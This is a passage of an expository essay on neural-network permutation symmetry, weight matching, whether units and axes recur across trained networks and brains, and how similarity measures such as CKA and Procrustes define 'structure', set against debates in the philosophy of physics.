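A small network might have two inputs, two hidden units with ReLUs, one output, and no biases. Suppose the first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3, while the second has incoming weights (−1, 2) and an outgoing weight of −1. We swap the units by giving each one the other's incoming and outgoing weights.

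| Input | Hidden activations | Output | Hidden activations after the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 6 | (0, 2) | 6 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 5) | −5 | (5, 0) | −5 |
| (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

Swapping both the incoming and outgoing weights of the two neurons doesn't change the output for any input, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. If we swapped only the incoming weights, the first input would give −2 instead of 6.

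A layer of h units has h! orderings (h × (h − 1) × … × 1). If no two units have identical weights, each ordering is a different setting of the weights that computes the same function. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ such settings. We can reorder each layer independently, so the numbers for separate layers multiply.

Standard training preserves this symmetry. If we swap two units in the starting weights and train on the same data in the same order, we get the same final network with those two units swapped. The role a unit ends up with therefore depends on the random starting weights, not on its position in the list.

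### Matching the units of trained networks

This symmetry causes problems when we merge two networks by averaging their weights, because the average of two networks that compute the same function can compute a different one. Suppose we average the network above with its swapped copy. Both hidden units then have incoming weights (0, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 1, and the outputs for the three inputs are 1, 3 and 3 instead of 6, −5 and 1. If we first undo the swap, the average is the original network.

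If we move in a straight line between the weights of two networks trained from different random starts, the loss (the error that training minimises) usually rises sharply before it falls again. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this barrier would mostly disappear if we first reordered one network's units to match the other's.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested the idea in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). They used three methods to find a good ordering: pairing units with similar activations, pairing units with similar weights, and searching directly for an ordering that gives a low loss midway between the networks. Matching removed the barrier entirely for some very wide image classifiers. It worked less well for narrower networks, and the paper includes a small counterexample in which no reordering removes the barrier.

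Later work showed that neuron order was only part of the problem. In *REPAIR* (2022), Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found that activations vary too little in an averaged network, even when the neurons have been matched first. Rescaling the activations reduced the remaining barrier by 60 to 100 per cent across many types of network. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues allowed reordering as well as rotations and other invertible maps where a transformer's design permits them. With these, they found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers, and between separately trained GPT-2 models.

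These results show that many differences between trained networks come from arbitrary choices of ordering or axes. They are weaker evidence that each unit has a counterpart in the other network. A matching method pairs every unit with some partner, even when no good match exists, and the barrier measures only how well the averaged network performs as a whole.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Swapping two electrons in the singlet state gives the same state, apart from an unobservable change of sign, whereas swapping the hidden units in the example changes the list of weights but not the function.

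Philosophers of physics have debated a similar difference. The physicist John Stachel argued that quantum mechanics and general relativity both support structuralism, because neither theory depends on which particle, or which point of spacetime, is which. Oliver Pooley objected that permuting particles leaves each quantum state unchanged, whereas permuting spacetime points generally produces a distinct solution with the same structure. Caulton and Butterfield (2010), in *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism*, accept Pooley's objection for bosons and fermions, but try to defend Stachel's analogy using paraparticles, a third kind of particle that quantum theory allows but nobody has observed.

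By Pooley's test, a weight setting is more like a spacetime than like a pair of electrons. Stachel's argument for structuralism still doesn't carry over to networks. If two solutions that differ only in which point is which are different possibilities, general relativity cannot predict which of them will occur. Structuralism solves this problem by treating them as one possibility. Networks don't have this problem, because the starting weights and the training data already settle which unit gets which role.

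Interchangeable neurons also differ from quantum particles in their statistics. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each of two units to choose its incoming weights from the same two options. The chance that the units get different weights is 1/2, whether or not we distinguish which unit gets which. Saunders (2013), in *Indistinguishability*, makes the same point about ordinary coins. Even if we treat "first coin heads, second tails" and the reverse as a single state, that state is still twice as likely as two heads. For two quantum coins that are bosons, two heads, two tails, and one of each are equally likely. A network's random starting weights follow the classical pattern, so they provide none of the statistical evidence that made physicists doubt the individuality of particles.

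Trained units also usually differ in their weights, so they are absolutely discernible. In the example, only one of the two units has incoming weights (1, −1). Caulton and Butterfield call an object an individual if it has some property that all the others lack. Their structuralist requires only that we can state this property without using names, and a unit's weights meet this requirement if we identify each connection by what it connects to. Most units are therefore individuals without any bare thisness, so French and Redhead's dilemma does not arise for them.

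The fact that swapping labels is harmless also doesn't show that the labelled things are unreal. Saunders argues that swapping them is equally harmless for classical particles. In 1902 the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs suggested treating two states of a gas as the same if they differ only by an exchange of exactly similar molecules. Critics replied that classical particles have trajectories, which tell them apart. Saunders answers that we can keep the trajectories and drop only the further question of which particle has which trajectory. The molecules still exist and move along definite paths.

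We lose very little by dropping names. Saunders cites a theorem that, for any fixed, finite number of things, whatever we can say about them in standard first-order logic without names, we can also say in a way that stays true however we permute them. For the example network, we would say that one hidden unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 3, and another has incoming weights (−1, 2) and outgoing weight −1. This description is enough to rebuild the network, although it leaves out which unit comes first.

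### Two units with identical weights

Units with identical weights are a harder case. The averaged network above has two, each with incoming weights (0, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 1. Swapping them leaves even the list of weights unchanged, which makes them more like the electrons. Identical units also reduce the number of equivalent settings, since a layer of h units with one such pair has h!/2 distinct orderings.

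Plain gradient descent keeps the pair identical. Suppose we train the averaged network on the input (3, 1) with a target of 6. The output is 1, which is 5 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, training changes a unit's outgoing weight in proportion to the error times the unit's activation, and its incoming weights in proportion to the error times the outgoing weight times the input. These quantities are the same for both units, so with a step size of 0.01, both outgoing weights rise to 1.025 and both sets of incoming weights become (0.15, 0.55).

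The same thing happens at every later step, so the two units always act as a single unit. Since ReLU activations are never negative and both units have the same outgoing weight, the network cannot give a positive output for one input and a negative output for another, so it can never relearn the original function, which gives both 6 and −5. This is one reason researchers start training from random weights. Dropout can also separate the pair by switching off one unit but not the other.

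While the two units remain identical, no property of their weights or activations distinguishes them, and no relation holds between them in one direction only. They may still be weakly discernible. For the input (3, 1), the averaged network's output is 1. Deleting either unit reduces it to 0.5, and deleting both reduces it to 0. Each unit is therefore related to the other in that deleting the two together removes more of the output than deleting one alone. No unit has this relation to itself, because deleting a unit "together with itself" is just deleting it once.

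Dieks and Versteegh's objection applies here. The relation describes what would happen if someone changed the network, much as the regulation describes what would happen if someone moved the euros. A single unit with incoming weights (0, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 2 computes the same function as the pair, so we cannot tell from the function whether there is one unit or two. We cannot tell from the similarity table either, because if both units have activation h for one input and g for another, they contribute 2hg to the inner product, and so does a single unit with activations √2·h and √2·g.

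The relation "stored at a different memory address from" avoids this objection. A computer running the network in the usual way stores the two units' weights at different addresses, so the relation describes the actual situation instead of a hypothetical change. It is symmetric and irreflexive, and it stays true if we swap the units. The pair also passes Dieks and Versteegh's test, since we can use the addresses as an outside reference to name the units without altering the network. In this respect the units resemble Black's spheres. In the published version of their paper, Dieks and Versteegh accept weak discernibility for classical cases of that kind.

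The charge of circularity remains, because two addresses can differ only if there are already two addresses. The charge matters if the relation has to explain why there are two units, but not if we only want evidence that there are two. It makes little difference to a list of features, because both units respond to exactly the same inputs and affect the output in the same way. A feature realist could therefore count two units and still list one feature.

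### What reordering leaves in place

Because of permutation symmetry, a unit's label carries no information. If unit 17 responds to French text in two separately trained networks, the shared number is a coincidence. Structuralists are right to treat this numbering as part of the notation.

But reordering the units removes none of them and leaves each unit's weights and activations intact. The set of native axes also stays the same. If two units are swapped, a feature direction that combines them, such as (0.6, 0.8), becomes (0.8, 0.6), but each unit keeps its coefficient. An argument against the axes needs a symmetry that mixes units, such as rotation, and a ReLU layer generally lacks that symmetry.

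The singlet state has one. Saunders points out that the state keeps the same form if we replace ↑ and ↓ in the formula with (↑ + ↓)/√2 and (↑ − ↓)/√2, so nobody could use it to decide between the two pairs of directions. These combinations relate to the originals much as the colleague's diagonals relate to the native axes in the toy case of the two researchers. In a network, by contrast, the activation vectors or the later weights may single out one pair, and reordering the units would not change which pair it is.

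## Whether individual axes recur across networks

Rotating a layer's activations leaves their Gram matrix unchanged. If the geometry of the activations were all that mattered, the rotated axes should therefore match the units of a second network as well as the original axes do. Researchers can test this by comparing each set of axes, one axis at a time, with the second network's units. If the rotated axes match less well, the difference must come from something the Gram matrix omits.

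*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes two hypotheses that this rotation test can separate. The convergent basis hypothesis is that networks starting from different random weights develop units that respond similarly. If so, rotation should make the match worse. The arbitrary basis hypothesis is that the networks may arrive at the same geometry, but with their axes randomly rotated relative to one another. In that case, rotation should make no difference.

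### A distance that changes under rotation

Unlike linear CKA, the test's measure has to be sensitive to rotations, but it should still ignore the order of the units. For layers of equal width, Khosla and Williams pair each unit in one layer with a unit in the other so that partners respond to the inputs as similarly as possible. Their soft matching distance extends this to layers of different widths by letting a unit divide itself among several partners. Each of the N units in the first layer has a weight of 1/N to give away, and each of the M units in the second must receive 1/M in total. Let xᵢ be the list of unit i's responses in the first layer, yⱼ the list of unit j's responses in the second, and Pᵢⱼ the weight that passes from i to j. The distance is

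d(X, Y) = √(min Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

where the sum runs over all pairs of units and the minimum over all permitted ways of dividing the weights. Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods between warehouses as cheaply as possible. Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from warehouse i to warehouse j, and the squared difference between the two lists of responses is the freight rate.

In the toy case of the two researchers, the native axes give the response lists (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), while the diagonals give (2.83, 2.83, 2.83) and (1.41, −1.41, 0). Linear CKA gives the two descriptions a perfect score. Under soft matching, the closest pairing has squared distances of 12.3 and 4.1, which average 8.2, so the distance is √8.2, or about 2.9. If we only swapped the two native axes, the soft-matching distance from the original would be zero.

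Many experiments use a related score instead, which for layers of equal width is the average correlation between partners.

### Image classifiers and sensory cortex

Khosla and Williams trained convolutional image classifiers on two collections of small photographs, then gradually applied a random rotation to one network's activations while comparing it with another network. The correlation score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened whether the two networks differed in their starting weights, their design, or the collection they were trained on.

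The effect of rotation is visible in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of the layer's filters detect edges at particular angles, but hardly any do after a random rotation.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) found that separately trained networks reliably share some features but not others. It also found groups of units that span the same low-dimensional subspace in several networks, but with different axes inside it.

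Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, came to a largely negative conclusion about whether individual axes recur. They paired the units of separately trained image classifiers and measured how closely the paired units matched. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the match, which stayed far from perfect. In all but the narrowest networks, units matched less closely between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. Wider networks were easier to merge by averaging their weights, but Brown and colleagues attribute much of this to robustness against noise, since averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage when the networks were wide.

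Brown and colleagues also found that the axes matter within a single network. They applied a random rotation to a layer of a trained classifier just before its nonlinearity, froze the layer and retrained the layers after it, but the retraining could not undo the damage. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never learned anything.

Axes are privileged if they differ from randomly rotated ones in some way that matters. The experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that axes can be privileged without being convergent, because each network requires suitable axes but different networks learn different ones. This is compatible with the results of Khosla and Williams, who compared trained networks with rotated copies of themselves rather than with untrained networks. A trained pair can match better than its rotated copies but worse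 than an untrained pair. Only the comparison with rotated copies holds the geometry fixed, so only that comparison bears on structural realism.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the work to hearing and to the brain in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in full in 2026. They found consistent axes between individual brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and artificial networks that process the same sense. Compared with other axes, these required fewer active neurons and less wiring, and they improved generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

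### Twelve language models

Language models are a harder test for the convergent basis hypothesis, because their residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applied the rotation test to the residual streams of twelve models from six families. Nine were transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2, and three were Mamba models.

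They gave each model 627 sentences and averaged the activation vectors of the tokens in each sentence. They left out the first token and any final punctuation, whose huge activations had inflated the results. For every unit in one model, they used 60% of the sentences to find the unit in the other model that correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They then measured each pair's correlation on sentences they had held back, and repeated the procedure with ten random rotations.

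Unlike soft matching, this method lets several units share a partner. Khosla and Williams criticise such scores because a wide layer offers more partners, which makes it look similar to everything. That flaw affects the size of the scores here but not the comparison between the original and a rotated copy, because both have the same number of axes.

De Varda and colleagues first compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but it appeared in all twelve pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest correlation, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs, so the effect does not depend on a shared design. These results show that the arbitrary basis hypothesis is false of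 these models, but close to true, since more than nine-tenths of the correlation remains after rotation.

The second comparison was with fMRI scans of nine people reading the same sentences. For each voxel (the small block of tissue that a scanner measures as one point) in the brain's language areas, de Varda and colleagues found the best-matching axis in each model. Rotating the model lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell for all twelve models in both. The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. The researchers used only the most reliable fifth of the voxels, and even these had an average correlation of only about 0.1 between their responses in different sessions. When the researchers counted only positive correlations, the second experiment's result became marginal, which they attribute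 to a peculiarity of the largest GPT-2 model.

Finally, they looked for single axes that track linguistic properties. Rotation again lowered the average correlation for every kind of property:

| Property | Drop after rotation | Models that declined |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Whether a sentence puts a noun in the right category (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
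| How strongly people associate a word with each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| How pleasant, exciting or controllable people find what a word refers to | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It matched better than the native axes for every model in every comparison. The margin was wide in comparisons with other models and linguistic properties, and smaller in comparisons with the brain. They therefore call the native axes partially canonical, meaning better than random axes but well short of the best rotation. In the vision networks and sensory cortices that Khosla and colleagues studied, the native axes were much closer to the best rotation.

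A single rotation worked almost as well for all sixteen linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. This is only weak evidence that the model has a true set of axes, tilted away from the native ones, because the tasks involve just 23 labels and ratings, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room to line up an axis with each.

The preference for native axes mostly develops during training. In pairs of Pythia models of five sizes, the difference between native and rotated scores averaged 0.003 before training, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 after training. The largest increase came after the first fifth of training. In all twelve trained models, a linear readout of the linguistic properties also depended on fewer units with native axes than with rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating information reduces interference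 between computations, though they did not test this.

### Why a hard task can fix the axes

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks contain units selective for particular categories, although nothing has biological importance for them. Such importance might explain why human brains have cells that respond selectively to faces, places or food, but the units in artificial networks need another explanation, which may be the nonlinearity. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks whose new activation functions single out directions other than the native axes. After training, the activations clustered only around those directions, which suggests that native axes are usually special because the nonlinearity acts along them.

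Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi give a mathematical version of this explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. Their weak–strong equivalence theorem concerns two networks, A and B, whose units compute a weighted sum and then apply a ReLU. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an invertible linear map, plus a constant, turns A's weighted sums into B's for every input. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B and the weighted sum of one is a fixed multiple of the other's. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier layer, provided the task uses every unit in that layer. A unit counts as used if its weighted sum crosses zero somewhere in the data and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight.

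The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU's graph at zero, where it changes from flat to rising. A linear map that loses no information can stretch or tilt the graph, but it cannot remove the kink or move it to a different input. Suppose A has two units, and we vary the first one's weighted sum z while holding the second one's at 1. A's activations have a kink at z = 0. If B's weighted sums are A's rotated by 45 degrees, they are (z − 1)/√2 and (z + 1)/√2, so B's activations have kinks at z = 1 and z = −1. Each network's next layer has kinks at the same values of z as the layer before it. Since no linear map can turn a kink at 0 into kinks at 1 and −1, networks that differ by this rotation at one layer cannot be weakly aligned at the next.

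In general, if the next layers are weakly aligned, A and B must have kinks at the same inputs. A used unit has its kink where its weighted sum is zero, so each used unit in A must have the same zeros as some unit in B. Two linear functions with the same zeros are multiples of each other, so these units are counterparts.

The guarantee is weaker when a task does not need every unit. Suppose every network of the given design that solves the task has at least m used units in a layer, and A's layer has d units. Then at least m/d of A's units have counterparts. If the task needs 400 units and the layer has 512, at least 78% of the layer's units have counterparts. Nobody has measured m for a real task. Yamins and Nayebi think m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra units are useful.

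Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, but they have not calculated some of the constants in its bound. Another theorem explains why adjacent layers might be weakly aligned. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and have no redundant units, alignment spreads backwards through the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. Whether training tends to avoid those weights is an open question. The very wide classifiers that Brown and colleagues tested probably have many more units than their task requires. If so, these theorems guarantee little about them.

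The weak–strong theorem also does not cover the residual stream, which has no unit-by-unit nonlinearity and therefore no kinks along its own axes. Yamins and Nayebi prove versions of the theorem for the feedforward and attention parts of a transformer and conclude that researchers should look for privileged axes in those parts. Weak alignment spreads through the residual stream but does not determine the stream's axes.

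The slight preference that de Varda and colleagues found in the stream must therefore have another cause. They suggest Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so gives the existing axes a special role. If one coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few feedforward units, it could also take on their pattern of responses, and the theorem gives reason to expect those units to recur. De Varda and colleagues leave testing this explanation to future work.

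### Recurring axes and recurring features

Feature directions can recur across networks even if native axes do not. Suppose two networks both have directions for French and German. In one network, each language has its own unit, while in the other, one unit responds to the sum of the two features and another to their difference. Both networks then represent the same features, but their units respond to different combinations of them. An axis can also recur without standing for any single property, as it would if both networks had a unit that responds to French text and to legal citations.

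In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how much a matching score falls when two networks arrange the same features differently. If each unit in one network represents one of several uncorrelated features, and each unit in the other mixes n of them equally, the best-matched units have a correlation of only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

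Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks on 64 artificial features. The two networks in a pair arranged their shared features differently, so few units had a close counterpart in the other network. When they replaced the units with the entries of sparse autoencoders, the soft matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units but fell for networks with eight, perhaps because those pairs had fewer features in common.

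Results for full-sized image classifiers mostly agree. Longon and colleagues found that dictionary entries matched across random seeds better than units did in both of the vision transformer layers they tested, and in a deep layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network. The entries matched worse than units in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might be constructing new representations instead of recovering existing ones, since nobody knows the true features of these classifiers.

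Studying the activations as a whole reveals other recurring directions. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that image networks with very different designs and training share a set of dimensions. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the human brain.

In a later study of ResNet-50, *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) argue that the natural axes are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The leading components developed almost fully within one pass through the training data and weaker ones took much longer, whereas individual units showed no clear order. This is good evidence about how features develop, but it does not show which axes the finished network depends on.

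If we rotate a network's activations, its principal components and dictionary entries rotate with them, but its native axes do not. The similarity structure could therefore determine what the principal components and dictionary entries are. Their recurrence across networks fits the dependence form of the ontic view, on which the relations among activations determine which directions are the features. The recurrence of native axes shows that networks share something the similarity structure leaves out.

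### A smaller invariance group

A structuralist can accommodate recurring axes by changing the definition of structure. Permutations of the units are a subgroup of the orthogonal transformations. If we treat only these permutations as changes of notation, each unit's list of responses becomes part of the structure. The soft matching distance then measures how much two structures differ, and recurring axes are structure that the networks share.

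For a ReLU layer, a structuralist has an independent reason, of the kind Weyl asked for, to choose the smaller group of reorderings, because reorderings are symmetries of the network and most rotations are not. The same reasoning favours the larger group, which includes rotations, for a residual stream with RMSNorm. To count the stream's axes as structure, the structuralist would have to appeal to something outside the finished model's function, such as the training algorithm.

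Choosing the smaller group means accepting that there is more to know about a layer than distances and angles. It also makes the epistemic view much less interesting, because the structure then includes every unit's responses and leaves out only the order of the units, which a feature realist can also treat as notation. The moderate ontic view loses less, since it already accepts objects and can define each unit by its responses and connections.

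A native axis may be privileged without being a feature. De Varda and colleagues stress that such an axis may still respond to several unrelated things. If the native axes in the toy case recurred in other networks, the first researcher would have evidence that they are privileged, but not that each represents a single property.

The partial results for language models are also hard to fit to either definition, because a group either includes a given rotation or does not. Under the larger group, the small but consistent advantage of native axes is not a structural fact, while under the smaller one, a language model and its rotated copy have different structures, even though they give the same outputs and the copy keeps most of the original's match with other models.

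## Which relations count as the structure

The choice between rotations and reorderings is one of several that a structuralist has to make, because activation vectors stand in many relations to one another. Newman's objection shows that the choice is necessary, because we can learn only how many things there are from a pattern with no relation named. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some structuralists respond by limiting the claim to natural or causally significant relations, while Ladyman and Ross deny that a relation is just a set of pairs. On either reply, a structuralist still has to name the relation to tell us much about the structure.

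### One layer with a stretched axis

If we multiply the first unit's responses by three in the two-unit layer with activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vectors become (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The distance between the first and second vectors grows from 1.41 to 3.16, and between the second and third from 1 to 3, while the distance between the first and third stays at 1. But a linear readout can still compute every weighted sum it could compute before if it divides its first weight by three. Whether the layer's structure has changed depends on which relations we count as structure.

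Metric structure consists of the distances themselves. Shape metrics compare this structure between layers. The simplest is the Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection. With both clouds of activation vectors centred, this distance is 1.58 between the original layer and the stretched one, and zero between the original and any rotated copy. RSA with Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, and gives 0.87 between the original and stretched layers.

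Williams, Kornblith and colleagues proposed shape metrics in 2021 partly because they obey the triangle inequality, so two layers that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Davari, Horoi and colleagues point out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that CKA lacks this property. Between one-unit layers, linear CKA is the squared correlation. If layers A and C each correlate at 0.87 with layer B but at 0.5 with each other, their CKA scores are about 0.75 with B and 0.25 with each other. Treating one minus CKA as a distance, A and C are each 0.25 from B but 0.75 from each other, which violates the triangle inequality. This makes it risky to sort networks into families by their CKA scores.

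CKA also requires a choice of kernel, the function that fills the table of similarities. Most researchers use linear CKA, which uses inner products and gives 0.85 for the stretched layer. The Gaussian kernel turns a distance d into the similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), where the analyst chooses the width σ. With σ = 1, stretching the layer changes the similarities for the three pairs from 0.37, 0.61 and 0.61 to 0.007, 0.61 and 0.011. The stretched table shows little more than that inputs 1 and 3 are close together and input 2 is far from both. A very wide Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same score as linear CKA, so a researcher can move from one notion of structure to another by adjusting the width.

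Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is usually the average correlation. CCA ignores distances, and the stretched layer gets a perfect 1. This makes it a suitable measure for anyone who thinks a layer's structure is whatever linear readouts can extract.

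With three inputs, though, a perfect score is uninformative, because a linear map followed by a shift can turn any triangle into any other. Any two-unit layer therefore gets a CCA score of 1 with the original as long as its three vectors do not lie on one line. Kornblith and colleagues raised this objection to measures that are unchanged by all invertible linear maps. Two variants of CCA restore some information about size. SVCCA first drops the directions along which activations vary least, and PWCCA gives more weight to the directions that contribute more to the layer's activations.

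Neighbourhood measures record only which inputs are nearest to each input. In the original layer, input 3 is the nearest neighbour of both the others and is equally far from each. After the stretch it is still nearest to both, but its own nearest neighbour is now input 1. Topological measures record how the points are connected. One of them, persistent homology, joins any two points within some threshold distance of each other, raises the threshold from zero, and records when separate pieces merge and when loops appear or fill in. The original three points all join at a threshold of 1. In the stretched layer, inputs 1 and 3 join at 1, and input 2 joins them only at 3. Stretching does not change topology, but a few separate points have no interesting topology until someone chooses a scale, and the result then depends partly on distances. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*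 (2025) proposes a hybrid whose kernel depends on an approximation of the curved surface near which the data lie.

Causal measures involve the rest of the network. In model stitching, researchers run the early layers of one network, pass the activations through a small trained map, usually linear, and feed the result into the later layers of another. If the combination performs well, the second network can use the first one's activations. We could stitch the stretched layer to the original's later layers with no loss in performance, because the map only has to divide the first coordinate by three. Intervening on the activations can also show which differences the later layers respond to. If the next layer takes input only from the first unit, the distance between inputs 1 and 3 doesn't affect the output, because those inputs differ only in the second unit.

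| Candidate | What it keeps | Effect of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Metric (Procrustes distance) | All distances | Distance of 1.58 instead of 0 |
| Kernel (linear CKA) | Centred inner products, up to scale | Score of 0.85 |
| Linear (CCA) | What linear readouts can extract | Score of 1 |
| Neighbourhood | Which inputs are closest | One tie broken |
| Topological (persistent homology) | Thresholds at which pieces merge | Last merger at 3 instead of 1 |
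| Causal (stitching) | What later layers can use | No loss |

### When similarity and function come apart

Linear CKA can fall a long way while a network's behaviour stays the same. Davari and colleagues calculated what happens when part of a centred cloud moves. Leave a fraction ρ of the activation vectors in place and move the rest a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, the CKA between the old cloud and the new one approaches

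ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √D,

where m is the mean of the vectors that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions that the cloud occupies. Because CKA centres the data, the same limit applies when one vector moves away from all the others, with ρ as that vector's share of the data and m as its original position. With 10,000 inputs, a vector of average length and D = 25, the limit is 0.0005. Two layers could agree exactly on 9,999 inputs and still count as almost entirely dissimilar. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, the network's output does not change at all.

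Davari and colleagues show that the CKA score can also fall when a whole class of inputs moves parallel to the boundary between it and another class, even though the same linear classifier still separates the two classes with the same margin. They altered several layers at once to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, and Klabunde and colleagues report that this barely changed the network's function.

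CKA can also miss changes that matter. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1, and only the second carries information about some property. Deleting the second unit destroys that information, but the CKA between the original and edited layers is 0.99995. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports the same weakness in trained networks. Removing the directions with the least variation barely lowered CKA, even when it made probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property from the activations) significantly less accurate.

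Their broader test was whether a measure gives larger distances to pairs of networks that differ more in function. On two language tasks, PWCCA did worse than CKA and the Procrustes distance. In another comparison, surveyed by Klabunde and colleagues, a topological measure called RTD tracked functional differences more closely than CKA did. No measure has been best in every comparison. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching on images built so that the first network would represent them in the same way as ordinary test images. CKA and stitching could disagree significantly on these images.

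Similarity and function do seem to be more loosely related. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defined similarity in three ways, based on rotations, rotations with scaling, and linear maps with a shift. As similarity approached its maximum, the probability that two representations supported nearly equal accuracy approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity also supported nearly equal accuracy.

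In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the table of activations, displayed as a picture, looked like two elephants. The altered network still assigned every image in the training set to the same class as before. The network's structure therefore changed drastically if we identify it with the similarity table, but not at all if we identify it with the classifications.

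### What activations alone leave open

Measures computed from activations also cannot determine how a network will learn. When the last layer is trained, each example's update is the outer product of the activation vector and the error vector, which records how far each output was from its target. Suppose a network has four outputs and two tasks use the same activations, but one task uses the first two outputs for its answers and the other uses the last two. For the same input, the errors might be (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) in one task and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) in the other, so the two updates would change entirely different weights.

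Any measure that uses only activations must give this pair of tasks the same score as a task paired with itself. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, uses a construction of this kind to prove that no such measure, including CKA, RSA and SVCCA, can determine how similar the updates are. In one experiment, Sweeney kept a language model's prompts fixed and changed only the words that stood for the answers. Activation-based selection identified the best task to train on first in only 20% of cases, which is no better than chance. A measure that also used the errors identified it in 66.7% of cases.

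The proof covers only the last layer and tasks that share a set of outputs, and Sweeney does not claim that CKA is always uninformative. In an image model, the correlation between CKA and the true similarity of the updates was 0.43. A structuralist could also object that the network is the same in both cases and only the task differs. That is fair if structure means how the activations are arranged now. It is less convincing for Ladyman's modal structure, which includes what would happen in other circumstances, such as further training.

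Even a well-chosen relation holds among a particular set of inputs, and the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. In the speech experiments by Khaous and Wisniewski, swapping vowel categories changed the gap between trained models and spectral features by more than twice its size, while changing the measure had less effect. As a share of the range between untrained networks and a perfect score, the gap was 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with linear CKA and 6.7% with the Procrustes distance. Any two of these measures ranked the 27 systems in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.94.

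Much of that agreement came from the easy contrast between trained and untrained systems. When Khaous and Wisniewski left out the untrained controls and looked only at English, the RSA and Procrustes rankings correlated at only 0.64. Rankings based on two random sets of fourteen vowel categories correlated at 0.84, but those based on sets of five correlated at only 0.31. So the choice of categories affected the size of the gap more than the choice of measure did, but it affected the ranking of systems more only when there were few categories.

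### Reasons for preferring one relation

Causal relevance is the most direct answer to Newman's objection, because a relation that the network uses is more than a pattern we could define on any large enough set. But different parts of a network use different relations. A ReLU acts on single units, attention computes inner products between tokens, and a linear output layer depends only on weighted sums. Causal relevance therefore selects a relation for each component, but not a single one for the whole network. Which relations are causally relevant also depends on the current weights, and further training could make later layers respond to differences between activations that they now ignore.

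Stability gives a better argument for distances. Braun and colleagues analysed linear networks with two layers of weights, in which a matrix W₁ produces the hidden activations H and a matrix W₂ turns them into outputs. Many pairs of matrices give the same outputs on the training data, and they allow almost any table of similarities among the hidden activations. Requiring low error on new data does not narrow the choice to a single table, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. For suitably scaled random noise, the expected extra error grows with

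‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

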